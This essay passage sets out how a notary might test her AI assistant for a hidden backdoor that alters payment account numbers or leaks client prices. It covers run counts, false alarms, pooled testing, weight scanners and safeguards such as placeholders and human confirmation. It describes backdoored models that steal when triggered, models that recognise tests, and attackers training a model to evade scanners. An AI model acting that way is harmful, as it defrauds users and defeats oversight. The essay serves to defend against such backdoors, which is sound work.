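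Four runs that meet the trigger condition are enough to detect a payload that fires 70 per cent of the time, since the chance that all four miss it is less than 1 per cent. If the payload fires 10 per cent of the time, four runs have about a 66 per cent chance of missing it, and a tester would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

A reasonable plan covers twelve facts: her name, profession, country, town, employer and language, the balance in the client account, the size of the payment, its date, the type of sale, the buyer's nationality and the length of her mail history. With ten past tasks, two versions and four runs of each, that makes

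12 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 960 runs.

If each run took one minute, the test would take 16 hours, so she could start it on a Friday evening and have the results on Saturday. She could cut the total to 520 runs by running the unchanged versions only once and comparing every altered version with them.

This plan can detect a payload that usually works. Slight differences in quality require far more runs. To tell a failure rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of runs per version is

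*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference when they do. Detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, the rates in CrowdStrike's most quoted comparison, takes about 410 runs per version. The 960-run plan has only 40 runs per version for each fact, so it would miss a rise of that size about 86 per cent of the time. It would reliably detect only a rise from 19 to at least about 47 per cent.

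The formula treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, but a paired test uses the same tasks in both. If every task that fails in the first version also fails in the second, the whole difference comes from the 8.2 per cent of tasks on which the versions disagree, and about 100 pairs are enough. The number needed will be between 100 and 410, depending on how consistently the model fails on the same tasks. Different tasks are also more informative than repeats of the same one. With 2,000 tasks a year, the notary has plenty for testing ordinary work, but she has only 12 large payments.

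### False alarms

The 960 runs contain 120 comparisons, one for each fact and task. If she tests each at the 5 per cent level, about six will look suspicious by chance, and there is a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one. Four runs per version are also too few to settle any single comparison. The most extreme result, four failures against none, would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which is unremarkable among 120 comparisons.

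One remedy is to combine the ten tasks, leaving one comparison per fact, and to require stronger evidence for each comparison. With twelve comparisons, detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent takes about 720 runs per version. If all twelve share one set of unchanged runs, the total is 13 × 720 = 9,360 runs, or six and a half days of computing at a minute per run.

Testing for wrong account numbers takes fewer runs if the tester does a short first round and then repeats only the suspicious sets. Suppose an ordinary model copies a number wrongly in 1 per cent of runs. Without any backdoor, 960 runs would produce about ten wrong numbers, but the chance that any of the 240 sets of four runs contains two or more is only about 14 per cent. A payload that fires 70 per cent of the time would produce at least two errors in 92 per cent of the sets that meet its condition. The tester can therefore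 repeat any set with two or more errors another ten times. An ordinary model would probably make no errors in those runs, while a backdoored one would make about seven.

She should count only the new runs when she repeats the test, because the runs that raised her suspicion stood out partly by chance. She should also expect some clusters of errors with innocent causes. A blurred scan of an invoice may cause the same misreading every time, but it will do so whether or not the prompt mentions her profession, so comparing the two versions will show that her profession isn't the cause.

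### What a rehearsal can miss

A user who tests an assistant by changing facts about herself won't think of every relevant fact. This matters little when she is checking an account number, because her real context contains all her facts whether or not she thinks of them. It matters more for advice, which she tests by changing a fact and comparing the answers. If the assistant gives her slightly worse advice because her office uses a certain brand of accounting software, changing her country won't reveal it. An existing list would help, such as the 57 attributes in 12 categories in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* Testing all 57 on ten tasks would take 2,320 runs, with four runs for each attribute on each task and four runs of each task with her facts unchanged.

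Changing everything at once takes fewer runs, so she could start by replacing herself, her office and her clients with invented ones throughout the context. Comparing that version with the original takes only 80 runs for ten tasks. If the results differ, she can find the fact responsible by delta debugging. The rewriting itself might also cause a difference, since an invented mailbox is usually tidier than a real one.

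Some harm is too subtle to score. A letter that hints at the lowest price a notary's client would accept may read well, and a grader who doesn't know the price would pass it. Graders also do better with more evidence. Sheahan and Carroll compared a model judge that could see the tested model's private reasoning with one that couldn't. Without the reasoning, the average error in predicted rates across categories of misbehaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An open-weight model usually exposes its reasoning, so the notary can record it, although a model with a backdoor may not mention the backdoor there. Human and machine graders shouldn't know which version produced each answer.

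The model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Using real material reduces this problem. When Williams and colleagues continued real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model, it took the conversation for a test about as rarely as models do in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Their simulation of the software around the model was weaker. The study's largest forecasting error was 21-fold, and would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated tools had matched the real ones perfectly.

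For the notary, the weak point is therefore probably the stand-in bank. A bank that answers instantly, never asks for a second password and shows the same balance after every payment would be easy to tell from a real one. She could record real replies and play them back. She could also let the copy of the assistant work alongside her for a few weeks, receiving each day's new mail and tasks while its orders go only to the log. She would then have much less to stage, but would have to do the risky jobs herself in the meantime.

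Her past material also contains nothing about future events or about kinds of sale she has never handled. Her result applies only to the assistant she copied, so she has to run the test again if she installs a new version of the model or connects a new account.

### Pooling tests without pooling files

One owner has only one name, one country and one set of habits, so many owners could test more circumstances by running the same script on their own files and publishing only the differences in results. The script could include instructions such as "repeat the last three completed payments, then repeat them with the profession changed". Each owner's report would be a few lines long, for example seven wrong numbers in ten unchanged runs and none in ten with another profession.

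The choice of participants matters more than their number. In the earlier example, a trigger fitted 50 of ten million users, so a random pool of 1,000 owners would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one of them. But those 50 were all notaries in a country with 200 notaries, so ten chosen at random from that group would include at least one victim about 95 per cent of the time. A professional association could organise such a test in a way that a forum of AI enthusiasts couldn't. An average over all participants would hide a single victim, so the organiser would have to find the owners with the largest individual differences and ask them for fresh runs.

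Volunteers have already uncovered hidden differences in treatment this way. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union recruited shoppers to test Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes four tests by video call and one in a conference room. The volunteers used their own Instacart accounts, or opened one. At the same moment, they added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices.

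About three quarters of the items had more than one price. An item's highest price was up to 23 per cent above its lowest, and basket totals differed by about 7 per cent on average. Each shopper saw only her own prices, so she could not notice the differences. In December 2025, Instacart said it was ending the programme, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

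The experiment found price differences but did less to explain them. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and earlier use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. That is consistent with price tests that assign shoppers at random, though only some of the groups reported their shopping history, and the volunteers were not representative of the population. Assistant owners who compare results could likewise discover that treatment varies without learning why. But each owner can change her own details and rerun the task, which a shopper could not easily do.

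The study also got usable submissions from only 193 of its 437 participants. Others sent incomplete screenshots, picked the wrong size of cereal box or chose the wrong shop. A script would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would mean running a stranger's code next to confidential files. The organiser would therefore have to publish the code, and each owner would have to run it offline and read the script's report before sending it.

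A few lines can identify someone when the group is small. "A notary with more than €500,000 in her client account received wrong numbers" may point to one person in a small town. Totals can also reveal an individual's result. If an association reports that 4 of 11 notaries saw the payload, and then 3 of 10 after one withdraws, anyone who knows who withdrew also knows that she saw it. Organisers commonly refuse to publish results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten. This helps protect participants, but it can also hide the result when a trigger fits only a few people.

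Randomised response, an old survey technique, offers a compromise. Each notary tosses a coin in private. On heads she reports her true result, and on tails she tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. Nobody can infer much from one person's "yes". If 50 of 200 notaries were affected, the association would expect 75 yeses, compared with 50 if nobody was, and chance would typically move the count by only about six. With 20 notaries and 5 affected, it would expect 7.5 against 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so roughly the whole profession would need to take part.

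### What inspecting the weights adds

The owner of an open-weight model can also have someone search its weights for a backdoor. This doesn't require rehearsing the circumstances that might trigger it, and the model can't recognise the search as a test because it isn't given a task.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to repeat the examples used to plant a backdoor. They tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. When the payload was a fixed sentence, the scanner found 36 of 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. When the payload was insecure code, it found five of six. In one of those, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

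The last step limits what the scanner can find. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers turn into a fixed text or whether the code becomes at least twice as vulnerable. Neither check would detect a changed account number. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could write new checks, but doing so requires some idea of what the payload does.

Microsoft says its work on the scanner focuses mainly on fixed triggers and doesn't cover triggers that depend on context. It adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that users reach only online. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

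Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether a test model would leak its semantic trigger, which was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, one related to the trigger. They did not run the full scanner, but the result suggests that semantic triggers leak much less than fixed strings.

Their own method, activation-matched finetuning, comes closer to addressing private-context triggers. The researchers retrain a clean model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model, on about 10,000 WildChat prompts to match the suspect's internal activity, then compare the two. To measure the remaining differences, they had a language model write 518 groups of ten new prompts without telling it about any backdoor, though they specified a few groups near the triggers by hand.

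Two of the test models have triggers that depend on the user. One is triggered when a federal employee, for instance at the Department of Justice, asks for a policy position, and the other when a user is in acute distress. The ranking scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the trigger come first.

| | Federal employee asking about policy | User in acute distress |
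|---|---|---|
| Gap on prompts that meet the condition, in standard deviations | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Gap on near misses | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Ranking score for all 518 groups (about 0.3 by chance) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Ranking score for the top ten (about 0.02 by chance) | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The test revealed the distress trigger more clearly than the federal one. Groups about a parent's recent death and a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.8 and 6.4 standard deviations above the average, so an auditor who read the top of the list would see the theme at once. The groups highlighted for the federal trigger scored only 2.8 to 3.1. They concerned education policy, questions that assume a political view, and users who claim to be civil rights lawyers. If the scores of the 518 groups followed a bell curve, about one or two would exceed 2.8 by chance. An auditor might still notice the link between policy and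 official roles, but she could also dismiss three groups near the top of the list as noise.

The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a model from another family as the reference for the distress backdoor, the gap on triggered prompts fell to about 4 standard deviations and the top-ten score fell to 0.1 or below.

An attacker who knows the method can try to hide from it by training the suspect model to resemble the clean one. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this made the payload less reliable. At the mildest setting, the group that had ranked first of 518 dropped to 31st, but the payload's firing rate fell from 100 to 48 per cent, and it also fired on 8 per cent of prompts that should not have triggered it. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide without sacrificing the backdoor. An attacker who wants to steal might accept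 half as many thefts, but probably not that many misfires, because ordinary testers would start to see the payload.

All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers have no evidence about much larger ones. The method ranks prompts but does not identify the trigger. It measures the gap before the model starts its answer, so it could miss a condition that the model detects only halfway through a task. The researchers warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

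The notary could strengthen the method by supplying her own prompts. Outside auditors have to hope that their 518 groups come close to the trigger, but her real payment files would activate a trigger that fits her circumstances. She would compare the gap between the two models on her real context with the gap on the altered copies. Nobody seems to have tried this, and her contexts are much longer than the chats used to match the two models, so the gap might be large in every version even without a backdoor.

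Once a paired test has produced both triggered and untriggered prompts, researchers could study how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this for models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. It breaks the models' internal activity into features, some of which distinguish triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But removing a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. The study also starts from triggers the researchers already knew.

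### Protections that don't depend on finding the trigger

The notary may not have the time or skill to run any of these tests, but she can still arrange her work so that a backdoor would have little to act on.

She could use ordinary software to replace the seller's name, the account number and the amount with placeholders before the text reaches the model, then fill in the real values from a register she has checked. The model would prepare a payment of "Amount 3" to "Account 17". A trigger that needs a large sum would then have no sum to respond to, and the model can't alter an account number it never receives. Removing her name and profession from the standing instructions is easy, but her deeds and letters will still reveal that she is a notary, so hiding the amount is probably more effective than hiding her identity.

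Using placeholders takes some programming and limits what the model can help with. If a clerk types an extra zero, the assistant can't catch the error because it never receives the number. Some tasks become impossible, such as checking that the price in a deed matches the price in the mortgage offer. She can measure the loss with a paired test that runs her past tasks with and without the placeholders.

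A second, unrelated model can check the first one's work. Each receives the seller's documents separately, and the software sends the payment only if both return the same account number and amount. If each misreads 1 per cent of payments, they will disagree on about 2 per cent, or roughly once every four years for a user who makes 12 large payments a year. She should reserve the check for payments and other work with a definite answer, because two honest models will word a letter differently, and even a 2 per cent rate across all 2,000 of her yearly tasks would produce 40 disagreements a year.

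Running a second model to compare answers roughly doubles the computation and may require a more powerful machine. It also gives another model access to the user's client papers, so the user should give that model no way to send anything. Two models without backdoors may still agree on a wrong number if both treat a forged invoice as real.

The simplest protection is for a person to confirm every large payment. A notary, for example, can call the seller on a number she already had, read the account number aloud, and compare it with the one in the bank's own app. The assistant must not supply the phone number or the confirmation screen, because it could falsify both to match its own payment order.

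Ten-minute calls for twelve payments take her two hours a year, worth perhaps €400. Her large payments total €10.8 million a year, so the calls are worth making if they prevent the loss of at least one payment in 27,000. They also catch forged invoices and typing mistakes, which are probably more likely than a backdoor.

The calls work because there are only twelve. If the assistant asked her to confirm all 2,000 tasks, she would soon approve them without reading. So she has to set a threshold, say €10,000, and a model with access to that figure could steal amounts just below it. Confirmation also works only for actions she can check beforehand. If the assistant gives away a client's lowest price in the middle of a long email, a phone call about the account number won't reveal it. She would have to read the email before it goes out, or keep the price out of the assistant's files.
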